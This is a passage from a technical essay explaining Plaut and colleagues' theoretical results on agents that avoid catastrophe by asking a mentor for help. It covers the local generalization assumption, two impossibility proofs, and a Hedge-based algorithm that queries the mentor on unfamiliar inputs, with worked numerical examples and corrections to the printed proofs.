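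The converse is false, although one sentence in the same January 2025 version states the implication in the wrong direction. The mentor who brakes at 50 metres is optimal and satisfies local generalization with L = 0.05, but the payoff for continuing jumps from 1 to 0 at 30 metres, so it is not Lipschitz continuous for any constant. With an optimal mentor, local generalization is therefore a weaker requirement than Lipschitz continuity, apart from the factor of 2.

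This matters because Lipschitz continuity is itself a doubtful assumption. *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for RL in Metric Spaces* (2021) reports that a common form of it, Lipschitz continuity of the Q-function, fails in many typical domains. The Q-function is the total reward an agent can expect after taking a given action in a given state. The finding does not refute local generalization, which concerns the payoff of a single step and allows sharp drops in payoff that the mentor keeps away from. But it weakens any defence of local generalization that rests on Lipschitz continuity being standard, especially if the payoff of one step has to reflect dangers further ahead, as a Q-function does. Whether local generalization holds for a real task depends on whether the mentor keeps a margin from such drops.

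### Any encoding will do

Plaut and colleagues defend the assumption mainly by arguing that the list of numbers describing a situation can be any encoding of it, not just a physical position or a raw image. Their JMLR paper gives the example of spots on X-rays. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry a similar risk of cancer if their density, location and so on are similar, so advice about one should carry over to the other. If the risk instead jumped for any spot larger than 3 mm, an encoding that recorded size as a single number might violate local generalization. A better encoding would treat the two spots as dissimilar.

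One such encoding adds a second number, equal to 0 for spots up to 3 mm and 1 for larger ones. This increases the distance between the spots from 0.1 in the first encoding to about 1.005, and any two spots on opposite sides of the limit are more than 1 apart. Payoffs never differ by more than 1, so with this encoding L = 1 is large enough for any mentor who changes action only at 3 mm.

The agent only needs to compute the distance from the current input to the nearest stored query whose recorded action matches the one it now proposes. It does not need to construct the encoding, know which one it is, or know L. Plaut and colleagues concede that computing this distance is far from trivial, but argue that detecting an unfamiliar situation is easier than building a full encoding. They add that Lipschitz continuity raises the same questions about the choice of encoding. They also cite research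 in psychology and education on how people transfer knowledge between similar experiences. That research supports the general idea, but not the specific claim that the loss in safety is at most proportional to distance.

Requiring that a suitable encoding exists is a very weak requirement, because the trick with the X-rays works for every task. Any encoding can be extended with one more number for each input, which records the mentor's action as 0 or 1. Inputs on which the mentor acts differently are then at least 1 apart, so local generalization holds with L = 1 for every mentor and all payoffs. But nobody can compute distances in this encoding without already knowing what the mentor would do, which is what the agent has to ask about.

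The distances must therefore be correct in an encoding where the assumption holds, and getting them right may require knowing where the dangers are. A person can often tell that an X-ray looks strange without knowing what is wrong with it, so the paper's claim that recognizing unfamiliar inputs is the easier task seems right in many cases. It is less convincing for the 3.1 mm spot, which would look ordinary to a detector of unusual images after a hundred spots of 3 mm. Unless the detector took into account that 3 mm is a medically important limit, the agent would not ask the mentor. Errors in measured distance thus affect safety as well as efficiency.

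A richer encoding also makes learning slower. Each number added to the encoding raises the dimension n, so more queries are needed to cover the space of possible inputs. In the JMLR paper's bound, the share of steps with a query shrinks with the number of steps T like T raised to the power −1/(2n + 2). If every other factor is set to 1, the share over a million steps is about 3% for n = 1 and 53% for n = 10. An encoding therefore has to separate situations that differ in danger while using as few numbers as possible.

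### What a large L costs

The value of L affects how safe the agent is, but not what it does. Each mistake adds at most L times the distance threshold to the additive regret, so the additive regret is at most L times the threshold times the expected number of mistakes. L therefore multiplies the regret bounds in both papers, but it does not appear in the bounds on the number of queries.

Doubling L doubles the bound for a given horizon T, and the bound falls so slowly as T grows that offsetting a larger L takes a very long run. For inputs described by a single number, the JMLR bound is roughly proportional to L divided by the fourth root of T. Replacing the mentor who brakes at 50 metres with the one who brakes at 31 makes L twenty times as large. If we ignore logarithmic factors, the horizon must then be 20⁴, or 160,000, times as long to restore the bound.

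The size of L also depends on the units. A value of 0.05 per metre is the same as 50 per kilometre, and this changes the bounds because the algorithm's threshold is a bare number that depends only on T and n. Suppose the car's distance from the obstacle ranges from 0 to 200 metres and the run has 10,000 steps, for which the second paper's algorithm uses a threshold of 0.01:

- In metres, the threshold is one centimetre. The permitted loss per mistake is only 0.0005, but it takes about 20,000 inputs spaced a centimetre apart to cover the range, which is more than the number of steps. The agent could end up asking almost every time.
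- In kilometres, the threshold is ten metres. About 20 inputs cover the range, but the permitted loss per mistake is 0.5.

These figures are illustrative and leave out the bounds' hidden constants. Both descriptions fit the same road and the same mentor. L times the range of the inputs does not depend on the units, and it is 10 in each case. A small L therefore helps only if the inputs do not also span a large range.

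As T goes to infinity, these differences stop mattering, because the threshold eventually becomes smaller than any fixed margin, whatever the units. The agent therefore doesn't need to know L. But to claim that an agent's risk over the next 10,000 steps is at most 1% above its mentor's, the people who deploy it would need an upper limit on L for their task, as well as the constants that the bounds leave out. The two papers are theoretical and do not estimate L for any real task. Estimating it from experience would be hard, because L depends on how dangerous the mentor's action for one situation would be in another, and testing the dangerous pairs would mean taking dangerous actions.

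Despite these difficulties, the assumption cannot simply be dropped. Plaut and colleagues prove that without it, learning can fail even when the policy class is very simple and the inputs are drawn at random. Their later result on reward applies a version of the assumption to the probabilities of moving from one state to another.

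## Two proofs that limited help is not always enough

Local generalization limits how much an agent loses by reusing advice, but the agent must first have suitable advice. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent whose query rate goes to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even with local generalization.

In this proof, and in the one for simple policies without local generalization, the mentor is perfectly safe, the payoffs never change, and the inputs are independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. So neither failure depends on bad advice, changing dangers or an adversary choosing the inputs.

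### A mentor who follows no pattern

The result about complicated mentors is Theorem 4.1 of the first paper. In the January 2025 version, any algorithm with sublinear queries has worst-case regret that tends to 1 as T grows. Regret in that version is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. The mentor in the proof always survives, so the agent's chance of survival tends to zero.

The ICML version uses logarithmic regret, which has no upper limit. It states that worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to L√(T/(q + 1)), where q is the expected number of queries in the worst case, and, as a corollary, that the agent's chance of survival tends to zero. The printed corollary takes the supremum of that chance over all environments. This cannot be right because some environments have only safe actions, and the surrounding text makes clear that the infimum is intended.

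The environment divides the range from 0 to 1 into f sections of equal width. In each section, a fair coin flip decides which of two actions is safe. The safe action has a payoff of 1 throughout the section, and the mentor always takes it. The other action's payoff is 1 at the section's edges and falls steadily to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle.

This environment satisfies local generalization. If the agent borrows an action from input x′ and it is wrong at x, the mentor must have taken that action in a different section, so x′ is at least as far from x as the nearest edge of x's section. The loss at x is exactly L times the distance to that edge, so it is at most L times the distance between x and x′.

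Both actions are perfectly safe at the edges of each section, so the coin for one section can land either way without affecting the next. Asking the mentor in one section therefore reveals nothing about any other. The agent can't learn from its mistakes either, because it never sees the payoffs.

The risk of catastrophe in any one step is tiny. With L = 1 and 31,623 sections, the wrong action at the middle of a section carries a risk of about 1 in 63,000. Catastrophe becomes likely only because the agent guesses wrong so many times.

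### Choosing the number of sections

If there are too few sections, the agent can ask the mentor once in each and never has to guess. If there are too many, each dip in payoff is so shallow that even hundreds of thousands of wrong guesses do little harm.

Suppose the run has a million steps, the agent makes at most 1,000 queries, and L = 1. In a section where it never asks, the agent guesses wrong half the time, and each wrong guess adds an average of L/(4f) to the total loss. The table gives rough estimates under these assumptions, taking the chance of survival to be e^(−total loss).

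| Sections | Share with no query, at least | Average loss per wrong guess | Total loss | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.00025 | 0 | 100% |
| 2,000 | 50% | 0.000125 | 31 | practically 0 |
| 31,623 | 97% | 0.0000079 | 3.8 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 0.00000025 | 0.12 | 88% |

The last row shows why one section per step is too many. About T/2 wrong guesses, with an average loss of L/(4T) each, give a total loss of about L/8. The chance of survival would stay near 88% for a run of any length, so this choice can't prove that catastrophe becomes nearly certain.

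Plaut and colleagues instead set the number of sections, f, near √(queries × T), which is 31,623 here. That is about 32 times the number of queries, and the number of steps, T, is about 32 times the number of sections. As long as the number of queries is sublinear in T, both ratios grow without limit as T grows. The share of sections the agent can ask about therefore goes to zero, while the total loss, roughly TL/(8f), goes to infinity.

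Choosing 2,000 sections would be far more dangerous for an agent that can never exceed 1,000 queries, as the table suggests. But the theorem limits only the expected number of queries, so an agent could toss a coin before the run and make 2,000 queries on heads and none on tails. On heads, it could ask once in each section and never guess, so it would survive about half of all runs. With 31,623 sections, this strategy fails because 2,000 queries cover only about 6% of them.

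Asking on a small fixed share of steps isn't enough for safety, though the paper's abstract could give that impression by contrasting this near-certain catastrophe with querying at a linear rate. In the environment with one section per step, an agent that asks on the first tenth of the steps covers about 9.5% of the sections and must guess on about 81% of all steps. With L = 1, its total loss is about 0.1 however long the run, so its risk of catastrophe stays near 10% instead of going to zero.

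### From unasked sections to catastrophe

The proof replaces the rough estimates with quantities that it can bound rigorously. With a million steps, 1,000 queries, L = 1 and 31,623 sections, it goes as follows:

1. Each query falls in one section, so at least 30,623 sections receive no query.
2. In each of these sections, the agent's choices are independent of the coin. The action it takes more often in the middle half of the section is therefore wrong with probability 1/2. With high probability, this happens in at least a quarter of the unqueried sections, or about 7,656.
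3. The middle half of a section receives about 15.8 inputs on average. With high probability, the sections from step 2 receive at least half that many on average, or about 7.9.
4. In those sections, the agent takes the wrong action on at least half of these inputs, or about 3.95 per section.
5. In the middle half of a section, every wrong action costs at least L/(4f), or about 0.0000079.

With 3.95 wrong actions in each of 7,656 sections and a loss of 0.0000079 per wrong action, the total loss is at least 0.239. The logarithm of a payoff is at most the payoff minus 1, so the chance of survival is at most e^(−0.239), or about 79%.

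The coin flips are only a device for the proof. If the agent does this badly on average over all patterns of coin flips, it must do at least this badly on some particular pattern. The mentor and payoffs with that pattern are the worst case. This kind of argument is called the probabilistic method.

The rough estimate of survival for the same environment is much lower. If we ignore the few sections with a query, the agent guesses wrong on half a million steps at an average loss of 0.0000079, for a total of 3.95, and e^(−3.95) is about 2%. The proof arrives at a total loss about sixteen times smaller because it cuts the figure in half four times:

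- It counts only inputs in the middle half of a section.
- It counts only half the expected number of those inputs.
- It counts only half the expected number of sections where the agent's more frequent action is wrong.
- In those sections it counts only half the steps as wrong, and it ignores wrong guesses in all other sections.

These cuts simplify the proof and do not matter in the limit, because a sixteenth of a quantity that goes to infinity still goes to infinity. But they matter a lot at a million steps, where 2% is a better guide to the actual danger. With so many independent coins, chance typically changes the total loss by only about 0.02.

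The 79% bound on survival assumes that enough inputs land in the middle halves, and the proof allows a chance of about 14% that too few do. Counting that 14% as certain survival raises the overall bound to about 82%. The 14% is very cautious, because the proof uses the same limit for thousands of sections together that it could use for a single one.

The next table shows both figures for longer runs in which the number of queries is the square root of the number of steps, again with L = 1.

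| Steps | Queries | Sections | Survival, rough estimate | Survival, proven upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 31,623 | 2% | 82% |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 1 million | 0.0004% | 46% |
| 10 billion | 100,000 | 31.6 million | practically 0 | 9% |

### Average and guaranteed limits on queries

The proofs in the January 2025 version assume that the number of queries never exceeds a sublinear limit. The paper's positive results limit only the expected number, so an algorithm may occasionally make far more queries. Proposition E.2 of that version shows that this difference does not affect whether subconstant regret is possible.

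Suppose an algorithm makes at most g queries on average, and we stop it from querying after √(gT) queries. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds a given level with probability at most its average divided by that level. If g is 1,000 and T is a million, the limit is 31,623 queries, and the algorithm would exceed it in at most 3.2% of runs. The limit makes no difference in the other runs. When regret is the difference between two chances of survival, it can't exceed 1, so the limit adds at most 0.032 to the expected regret. In general, the limit adds at most √(g/T), which goes to zero as T grows if g is sublinear in T.

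We can therefore turn an algorithm that limits its queries only in expectation into one with a guaranteed limit, with a vanishing increase in regret. If every algorithm with a guaranteed limit has worst-case regret that tends to 1, so does every algorithm with only an expected limit. The argument does not carry over directly to logarithmic regret, because a single bad run can have infinite logarithmic regret. But if the mentor is perfect and the algorithm's expected chance of survival goes to zero, its expected logarithmic regret must still go to infinity.

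The ICML version omits the proposition and works with expected queries directly. This leaves a small gap in its proof, because one step uses the expected number of queries where it needs the actual number. Suppose that, with probability 1/1,000, an agent queries on every step, and otherwise it never queries. It makes 1,000 queries on average over a million steps, but in one run in a thousand, almost every section contains a query. The printed lemma gives a far smaller probability for this. Markov's inequality repairs the proof by showing that the chance that the agent queries in more than half the sections is at most 2g/f, which goes to zero.

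### One fatal interval

The mentor in the coin-flip environment may change actions thousands of times. Suppose instead that the mentor takes action 1 inside a single interval and action 0 everywhere else. The class of such policies has VC dimension 2 and the inputs are uniform, so an ordinary online learner can achieve sublinear regret.

Theorem E.3 of the January 2025 version (Theorem E.2 in the ICML paper) shows that this simplicity does not protect the agent without local generalization. The payoff is 1 if the agent's action matches the mentor's and 0 if it doesn't, so a single mismatch causes catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues again divide the range into f sections and choose one at random. The mentor takes action 1 only in that section. Local generalization fails for every L because the payoff of action 0 drops from 1 to 0 exactly where the mentor switches to action 1.

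With a million steps, 1,000 queries and 31,623 sections, the agent has at most a 3.2% chance of asking in the hidden section. About 32 inputs will land there, and taking action 0 on any of them is fatal. Taking action 1 in a section where the agent has not asked is also fatal unless that section is the hidden one, which has a chance of at most 1 in 30,623. The agent therefore has about a 97% chance of causing a catastrophe. The constants in the printed proof guarantee only 83%, because the proof again allows a 14% chance that no input lands in the hidden section, while the exact chance is about 2 in 100 trillion.

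This problem is easy by the usual standard, because an agent that never asks for help and always takes action 0 matches the mentor on about 99.997% of steps.

The calculation behind the 3.2% contains a slip in the January 2025 version. Suppose the agent's first i − 1 queries have all missed the hidden section. At least f − i + 1 sections remain, all equally likely, so the next query misses with a probability of at least (f − i)/(f − i + 1). Multiplying these fractions for k queries gives

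(f − 1)/f × (f − 2)/(f − 1) × … × (f − k)/(f − k + 1) = (f − k)/f,

because each numerator cancels the next denominator. With 1,000 queries, this is 30,623/31,623, or 96.8%.

The printed proof has "at most" (≤) where it needs "at least" (≥) in its bound on the chance of missing. The stated reason is that this probability could be 0 if the agent asks twice in the same section, but a repeated query in a section already ruled out is certain to miss, so the probability is 1. An upper bound on the chance of missing can't show that the agent is likely to miss. The argument works with the sign reversed, as it is in the ICML version. Both versions also omit a minus sign in the bound on the chance that no input lands in the hidden section. The printed formula, e^(T/(16f)), gives about 7.2 for these numbers, which isn't a useful bound because a probability can't exceed 1. The next line has the correct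 exponent, so the conclusion is unaffected.

Local generalization would help here by limiting the risk that each mistake adds. With L = 1, taking action 0 in the hidden section could add a risk of at most about 1 in 63,000 per step, because every point in the section is within that distance of an input where the mentor takes action 0. The agent that never asks would still make about 32 mistakes, but its total added risk would be at most 0.05%.

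### What a worst case leaves open

The coin-flip environment shows that local generalization is not enough for an arbitrary mentor. Its mentor can produce any pattern of actions at the middles of the f sections, so the policy class has VC dimension f, which grows without limit as T grows. Plaut and colleagues note that the VC dimension must be unbounded here, because their algorithm succeeds on σ-smooth inputs when it is finite. The proof does not show that finite VC dimension is the only restriction that would work.

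The proof's mentor changes actions thousands of times between 0 and 1, but an agent can face thousands of regions without such fine divisions, because real situations usually need more than one number to describe them. If ten numbers describe each input and we divide each number's range into only three parts, there are 3^10, or 59,049, regions. An agent with 1,000 queries must leave at least 98% of them unqueried. These regions are also much wider than the sections in the proof, so the loss from a wrong action could be as high as L/6 at the centre of a region. The assumption that the mentor's action in one region reveals nothing about the others is contrived. Human supervisors probably follow rules that cover many regions at once, and an agent that knew the form of those rules could learn from far fewer queries.

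The hidden interval likewise shows that a simple policy class is not enough by itself, but it does not show that local generalization is the only assumption that would help. Plaut and colleagues conclude only that some additional assumption is necessary, and they suggest Bayesian inference as a possible alternative. In this example, even knowing a minimum width for the interval would be enough. Suppose the agent knows that the interval is at least 0.01 wide, and it asks whenever the answers so far leave the mentor's action uncertain. It never makes a mistake, and it needs only a few hundred queries on average over a million steps. Once its queries are less than 0.01 apart, it cannot have missed an interval of that width.

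In these worst-case results, the adversary picks the environment after it knows the algorithm and the horizon, so it can pick a different environment for each horizon. The theorems therefore don't imply that an agent in one fixed environment becomes less safe as its runs get longer.

For example, suppose the agent doesn't know the interval's width. It asks on each of the first 1,000 steps of a million-step run, and afterwards only when an input lies in the gap between a known 0 and a neighbouring known 1. If the interval is 0.01 wide, the probability that the agent fails to find it in the first 1,000 steps is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If the agent finds it, only the exact positions of its edges remain uncertain, so the agent needs about 28 more queries on average and never makes a mistake.

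If the initial period of asking grows like √T, the chance of missing an interval of any fixed width goes to zero. But at any given horizon, the agent will almost certainly miss a narrow enough interval. In the million-step run, it misses an interval of width 0.001 about 37% of the time and one of width 1/31,623 about 97% of the time. To judge whether this agent is safe for a particular task, a designer would need to know how small a dangerous region could be, which the theorem does not determine.

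Some guarantees include such facts about the environment explicitly. Plaut and colleagues contrast their own worst-case bound with one that Maillard and co-authors published in 2019. The 2019 bound includes a number, γ*, that roughly measures how bad an irreversible action can be in a given environment. Such a bound can be much stronger where irreversible actions are mild, but relying on it requires knowing or estimating γ*. In the worst case, both the regret bound and the amount of help grow in proportion to T.

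## An algorithm that asks when an input is unfamiliar

Each of the impossibility proofs omits one assumption, either a learnable policy class or local generalization. Plaut and colleagues prove that the two together are enough. Their algorithm needs a known policy class that contains the mentor's policy and has finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension if the inputs are σ-smooth.

The agent follows a standard online learner on familiar inputs, which limits how many mistakes it makes. It asks the mentor about unfamiliar inputs to limit the harm any one mistake can do.

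A number ε between 0 and 1 determines how often the agent asks at random, how close an earlier query must be before the agent relies on it, and, for σ-smooth inputs, how finely the agent approximates the policy class. A smaller ε makes the agent safer but more dependent on the mentor.

### Hedge

The online learner is a modified version of Hedge, an algorithm that Freund and Schapire published in 1997. Hedge keeps a weight for every policy in a finite class, and all weights start at 1. In each round, it draws a policy with probability proportional to its weight and takes that policy's action. When it learns the correct action, it multiplies the weight of every policy that was wrong by a factor below 1. Suppose there are three policies and the factor is 0.5. If the first policy has been wrong twice and the others have always been right, the weights are 0.25, 1 and 1, and Hedge draws the first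 policy with a probability of about 11%.

Ordinary Hedge learns the correct action in every round, but an agent with a mentor learns it only by asking. The modified version therefore queries the mentor with probability p = 1/√(εT) on each step and updates the weights when it does.

Russo, Celli, Colini Baldeschi and colleagues (2024) analysed this version of Hedge in *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries*. In their model, a query reveals the best action before the learner chooses, and the learner observes losses only on steps with a query. With k queries over T steps, they prove regret of order T²/k² once k is at least about T^(2/3). The best possible rate for a learner that gets the same feedback without the advice is T/√k. Ignoring constants, a million steps and 100,000 queries give regret of 100 with the advice and about 3,162 without it. The advice helps this much because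 the learner makes no avoidable error on the steps where it asks, which offsets part of the regret from learning.

The coin must be random because the adversary may respond to the agent's past behaviour. If the agent updated its weights only on the first 100,000 steps, the adversary could show it uninformative inputs then and difficult ones afterwards. With an independent coin, the adversary cannot predict which inputs the agent will check. Russo and colleagues state their result for an adversary that fixes the sequence in advance, but Plaut and colleagues argue that it also holds for one that adapts, because each toss is independent of everything before it.

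For a class of N policies, each random query multiplies a wrong policy's weight by e^(−η/p), where η is the larger of √(p log N/(2T)) and p²/√2. When the second value is larger and p = 0.1, a wrong policy loses about 7% of its weight at each random query. The proof needs the division by p because it runs Hedge on losses scaled up by 1/p, which makes up for the steps on which the agent observes nothing. The published pseudocode leaves out the division, and without it the agent learns about ten times more slowly at p = 0.1.

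### Finite stand-ins for infinite classes

Hedge needs a finite list of policies, but most policy classes of interest are infinite. The agent therefore runs Hedge on a cover, a finite set that approximates every policy in the class. Plaut and colleagues use a different kind of cover for each of their two settings.

For σ-smooth inputs, the algorithm uses a smooth ε-cover, which is a set of policies chosen so that every policy in the class disagrees with at least one of them on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn uniformly at random. Suppose each policy takes action 1 when a reading between 0 and 1 reaches some cut-off. With ε = 0.01, the 50 cut-offs 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, ..., 0.99 form a cover, because every possible cut-off is within 0.01 of one of them. In general, a class with VC dimension d has a cover of at most (41/ε)^d policies.

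The adversary can increase the frequency of the stand-in's errors by a factor of at most 1/σ, so the stand-in disagrees with the original policy with probability at most ε/σ.

An approximate stand-in for a policy is no use if the adversary can choose exact inputs, because the adversary could pick only inputs on which the two disagree. When the policy class has finite Littlestone dimension d, Plaut and colleagues use an adversarial cover. For every sequence of T inputs and every policy in the class, some member of the cover agrees with the policy on the entire sequence. There is such a cover with at most (eT/d)^d members, where e is about 2.718.

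The construction comes from a textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David. Each member runs Littlestone's optimal algorithm but overrides its prediction on a fixed list of at most d steps. Littlestone's algorithm makes at most d mistakes, so one of these lists contains exactly the steps on which it would be wrong, and the member with that list is always right.

For example, suppose each policy takes action 1 on a single input and action 0 on all others. This class has Littlestone dimension 1, and its cover has T + 1 members. One member always takes action 0. Each of the other T members takes action 0 until a particular step, takes action 1 on that step, and afterwards takes action 1 only if the same input returns.

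The members of an adversarial cover therefore respond to earlier inputs, although the paper's definition calls them policies. No finite set of ordinary policies would work in this example. There are infinitely many inputs, so for some pair of them, each policy in the set would take the same action on both. None could then take action 1 on one and action 0 on the other.

### The algorithm step by step

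Before the run, the agent builds the cover, gives every policy in it a weight of 1 and creates an empty store of queries. Each step then proceeds as follows:

1. The agent observes the input x and tosses the biased coin.
2. If the coin calls for a random query, the agent asks the mentor, lowers the weights of the policies that were wrong and selects a policy with the lowest loss on x. This policy matches the mentor's action if any policy in the cover does.
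3. If the coin does not call for a query, the agent draws a policy in proportion to the weights.
4. The selected policy proposes an action y. The agent looks for the nearest stored query where the mentor took y.
5. If that query is more than ε^(1/n) away, or there is no such query, the input is unfamiliar. The agent asks the mentor, unless it has already done so on this step, takes the mentor's action, and stores the input with that action.
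6. If the input is familiar, the agent takes y and stores nothing.

The distance threshold is ε^(1/n), where n is how many numbers describe an input. An n-dimensional box with sides of this length has volume ε whatever n is, which later makes it easy to count unfamiliar inputs.

The agent keeps a set of weights, which it updates using random queries, and a store of queries about unfamiliar inputs. It stores a random query only if the input is also unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues explain that their bounds don't require storing the other random queries, and that doing so would complicate the proof.

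The agent also doesn't update the weights when it asks only because an input is unfamiliar, even though the answer shows which policies were wrong. The bound for Hedge assumes that an independent coin flip decides whether the weights change at each step. Updating on unfamiliar inputs would break this assumption, because the adversary has a lot of influence over which inputs are unfamiliar and might arrange for a generally good policy to be wrong on exactly those.

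### Six pressure readings

Suppose the agent controls a boiler. The input is a pressure reading between 0 and 1, and the actions are "run" and "vent". The mentor vents at 0.5 or above. Venting is always safe. Running is safe below 0.5, but above that its payoff falls by 0.02 for every 0.1 of extra pressure, so local generalization holds with L = 0.2.

The policy class contains every possible cut-off, and the cover contains five of them: 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the chance of a random query and the distance threshold are both 0.1. The theorem's threshold for a run of this length is 0.01, but the larger one makes the example shorter. The table shows six invented steps, with a random query only on the last.

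| Step | Pressure | Selected policy | Nearest stored query with that action | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | Cut-off 0.7: run | None | The agent asks, the mentor runs, and the agent stores "run at 0.20" |
| 2 | 0.26 | Cut-off 0.9: run | 0.20, at distance 0.06 | The agent runs without asking |
| 3 | 0.45 | Cut-off 0.3: vent | None | The agent asks, the mentor runs, and the agent stores "run at 0.45" |
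| 4 | 0.48 | Cut-off 0.1: vent | None | The agent asks, the mentor runs, and the agent stores "run at 0.48" |
| 5 | 0.52 | Cut-off 0.7: run | 0.48, at distance 0.04 | The agent runs without asking, though the mentor would vent |
| 6 | 0.40 | Cut-off 0.5: run | 0.45, at distance 0.05 | The agent asks at random, the mentor runs, and the agent stores nothing |

On step 5, the agent makes a mistake without noticing. The payoff for running at 0.52 is 0.996, so the mistake adds a 0.4% risk of catastrophe. Local generalization guarantees in advance that the added risk is at most 0.2 × 0.04, or 0.8%.

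On step 6, the policies with cut-offs 0.1 and 0.3 are wrong, and their weights fall from 1 to about 0.91. On the next step without a random query, the chance of drawing one of them is 38%, down from 40%. Both policies were also wrong on steps 3 and 4, but the weights did not change then because those queries were not random.

Step 5 also shows why the distance rule needs Hedge. If the pressure keeps returning to 0.52 and the agent keeps proposing to run, the input stays familiar, so the distance rule never triggers a query. Only a random query can reveal the mistake. That query will lower the weights of the policies with cut-offs 0.7 and 0.9, making the agent less likely to repeat it.

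### How many mistakes the agent makes

The proof first bounds the number of steps on which the selected policy proposes the wrong action. The argument is short if one of the N policies in the cover is always right, as in an adversarial cover.

Let q be the share of the total weight that belongs to policies that are wrong on the current input. This is also the chance that the agent proposes the wrong action on a step without a random query. A random query multiplies the wrong policies' weights by e^(−c), where c = η/p, so it multiplies the total weight by

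1 − q(1 − e^(−c)) ≤ e^(−q(1 − e^(−c))).

The total weight starts at N and never falls below 1, because the policy that is always right keeps its full weight. The values of q on all steps with random queries therefore add up to at most log N/(1 − e^(−c)).

Each step has a chance p of a random query, whatever q is. The expected sum of q over all steps is therefore at most 1/p times as large, which is log N/(p(1 − e^(−c))). Since c is at least p/√2, the bracket 1 − e^(−c) is at least p/2, and so

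expected mistakes ≤ 2 log N/p² = 2εT log N.

Plaut and colleagues derive the same bound, up to a constant factor, from a result of Russo and colleagues. That result also applies when no policy in the cover is always right, because it bounds how many more mistakes the agent makes than the best policy in the cover. With σ-smooth inputs, the policy in the cover that stands in for the mentor is wrong on at most εT/σ steps on average, which adds only another multiple of εT to the bound.

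In a run of a million steps with n = 1, the theorem sets ε to 0.0001, so p is 0.1. For a class of Littlestone dimension 1, the cover has at most 2.7 million members and log N is at most 14.8. The bound is roughly 2,960 mistakes, or 0.3% of steps. It stays small even for a class with millions of policies because it depends on the logarithm of their number.

The bound can be improved when a policy in the cover is always right. If each random query multiplied the weights of wrong policies by e^(−1), the same argument would give at most about 1.6 (log N)/p mistakes, or about 234 in this example.

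This part of the argument fails for the coin-flip mentor from the impossibility proof. With 31,623 sections, the mentor's policy class has VC dimension 31,623, so the logarithm of the bound on the cover's size is about 409,000. The limit on mistakes would then be about 80 million, which is useless because the run has only a million steps.

### How much each mistake costs

Limiting the agent to 2,960 mistakes would not help if any one of them could be fatal. The distance rule prevents this because local generalization limits the loss from relying on a nearby earlier query to L × ε^(1/n). The agent loses nothing when it takes the mentor's action, whether or not it asked.

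The additive regret is therefore at most

L × ε^(1/n) × (number of mistakes).

In the example with a million steps, the threshold is 0.0001, so the expected additive regret is at most about 0.3 × L. The gap between the products is at most the gap between the sums, so this also limits how far the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe can fall below the mentor's. For the mentor who brakes at 50 metres, L is 0.05 and the limit is about 1.5 percentage points. If L were 1, the limit would be about 30 percentage points.

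The logarithmic form needs one more condition because it divides by the agent's lowest payoff. Let m₀ be the mentor's lowest payoff. If L × ε^(1/n) is at most m₀/2, the agent's payoff never falls below m₀/2, and the logarithmic regret is at most 2/m₀ times the additive bound. This condition holds for every long enough run, and the agent doesn't need to check it. With L = 10 and m₀ close to 1, the run must last about 90 steps when n = 1 and about 46 trillion steps when n = 10.

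The hidden fatal interval defeats this part of the argument. A mistake there always costs 1, however close the nearest stored query is.

### How many times the agent asks

The coin accounts for pT = √(T/ε) queries on average, or 100,000 in the example. We still have to count the queries about unfamiliar inputs.

If the algorithm queried only inputs more than ε^(1/n) from every stored query, the stored queries would all be at least that far apart. Such a set of points is called a packing, and a bounded space can hold only a limited number of them. On an interval of length 1 with a threshold of 0.0001, there would be at most about 10,000.

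Steps 3 and 4 of the boiler example show that this argument is wrong. The agent stored queries at 0.45 and 0.48, only 0.03 apart, although the threshold was 0.1. On step 4, it proposed to vent, so it looked only for stored queries where the mentor had vented and ignored the nearby one where the mentor had run. If the agent kept proposing to vent at pressures near 0.45, it would keep asking despite the limited space.

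Plaut and colleagues repair the argument by separating these queries according to whether the agent's proposal was right:

- If the proposal was wrong, the step already counts as one of Hedge's mistakes. There are at most about 2,960 of these on average in the example.
- If the proposal was right, the packing argument works. Take two such queries where the mentor chose the same action, say "run". On the later one, the agent proposed to run, so it compared the input with the earlier query. It found the input unfamiliar, so the two must be more than ε^(1/n) apart.

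The correctly proposed queries for each action therefore form a packing. With two actions, there are at most about 20,000 such queries in the example. Adding the 100,000 random queries and the 2,960 wrong proposals gives about 123,000 queries on average in a million steps, or 12% of the steps.

In n dimensions, the number of points in such a packing is at most proportional to Dⁿ/ε, where D is the largest distance between any two inputs in the run (the paper calls this their diameter). The agent doesn't need to know D in advance, so the algorithm works even if the space of possible inputs is unbounded. But the bound grows quickly with D in high dimensions. With n = 10, doubling D multiplies the bound by 1,024.

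### The rates

Theorem 5.1 combines the three parts of the proof for general ε. If we ignore all factors except T and ε, the regret is Tε^(1 + 1/n) and the number of queries is √(T/ε) + Tε + 1/ε. Reducing ε lowers the regret because mistakes become fewer and less severe, but the agent makes more queries.

Theorem 5.2 sets ε = T^(−2n/(2n+1)). The expected logarithmic regret is then at most of order

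(dL/(σm₀)) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T,

and the expected number of queries is at most of order

T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × ((d/σ) log T + E[diameterⁿ]),

where d is the VC or Littlestone dimension and E denotes the average over runs. For finite Littlestone dimension, σ plays no role and we can set it to 1. The same bound on regret holds for additive regret without the factor 1/m₀. In the January 2025 version, Plaut and colleagues stated the additive bound separately as Theorem 5.3, while the ICML version includes it in Theorems 5.1 and 5.2.

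The regret and the share of steps with a query both go to zero. The next table evaluates the powers of T for a million steps, with every other factor set to 1. Its values illustrate the rates and are not guarantees for any real task.

| Numbers per input, n | Distance threshold | Mistakes | Regret | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 16 | 0.06 | 251,000 |
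| 5 | 0.08 | 3.5 | 0.28 | 534,000 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 1.9 | 0.52 | 720,000 |

Both columns on the right get worse as n rises. In a space with many dimensions, most inputs are far from every stored query, even when there are many queries, so the theorem needs a wider threshold. Mistakes become rarer because the agent asks at random more often, but each one can do much more harm.

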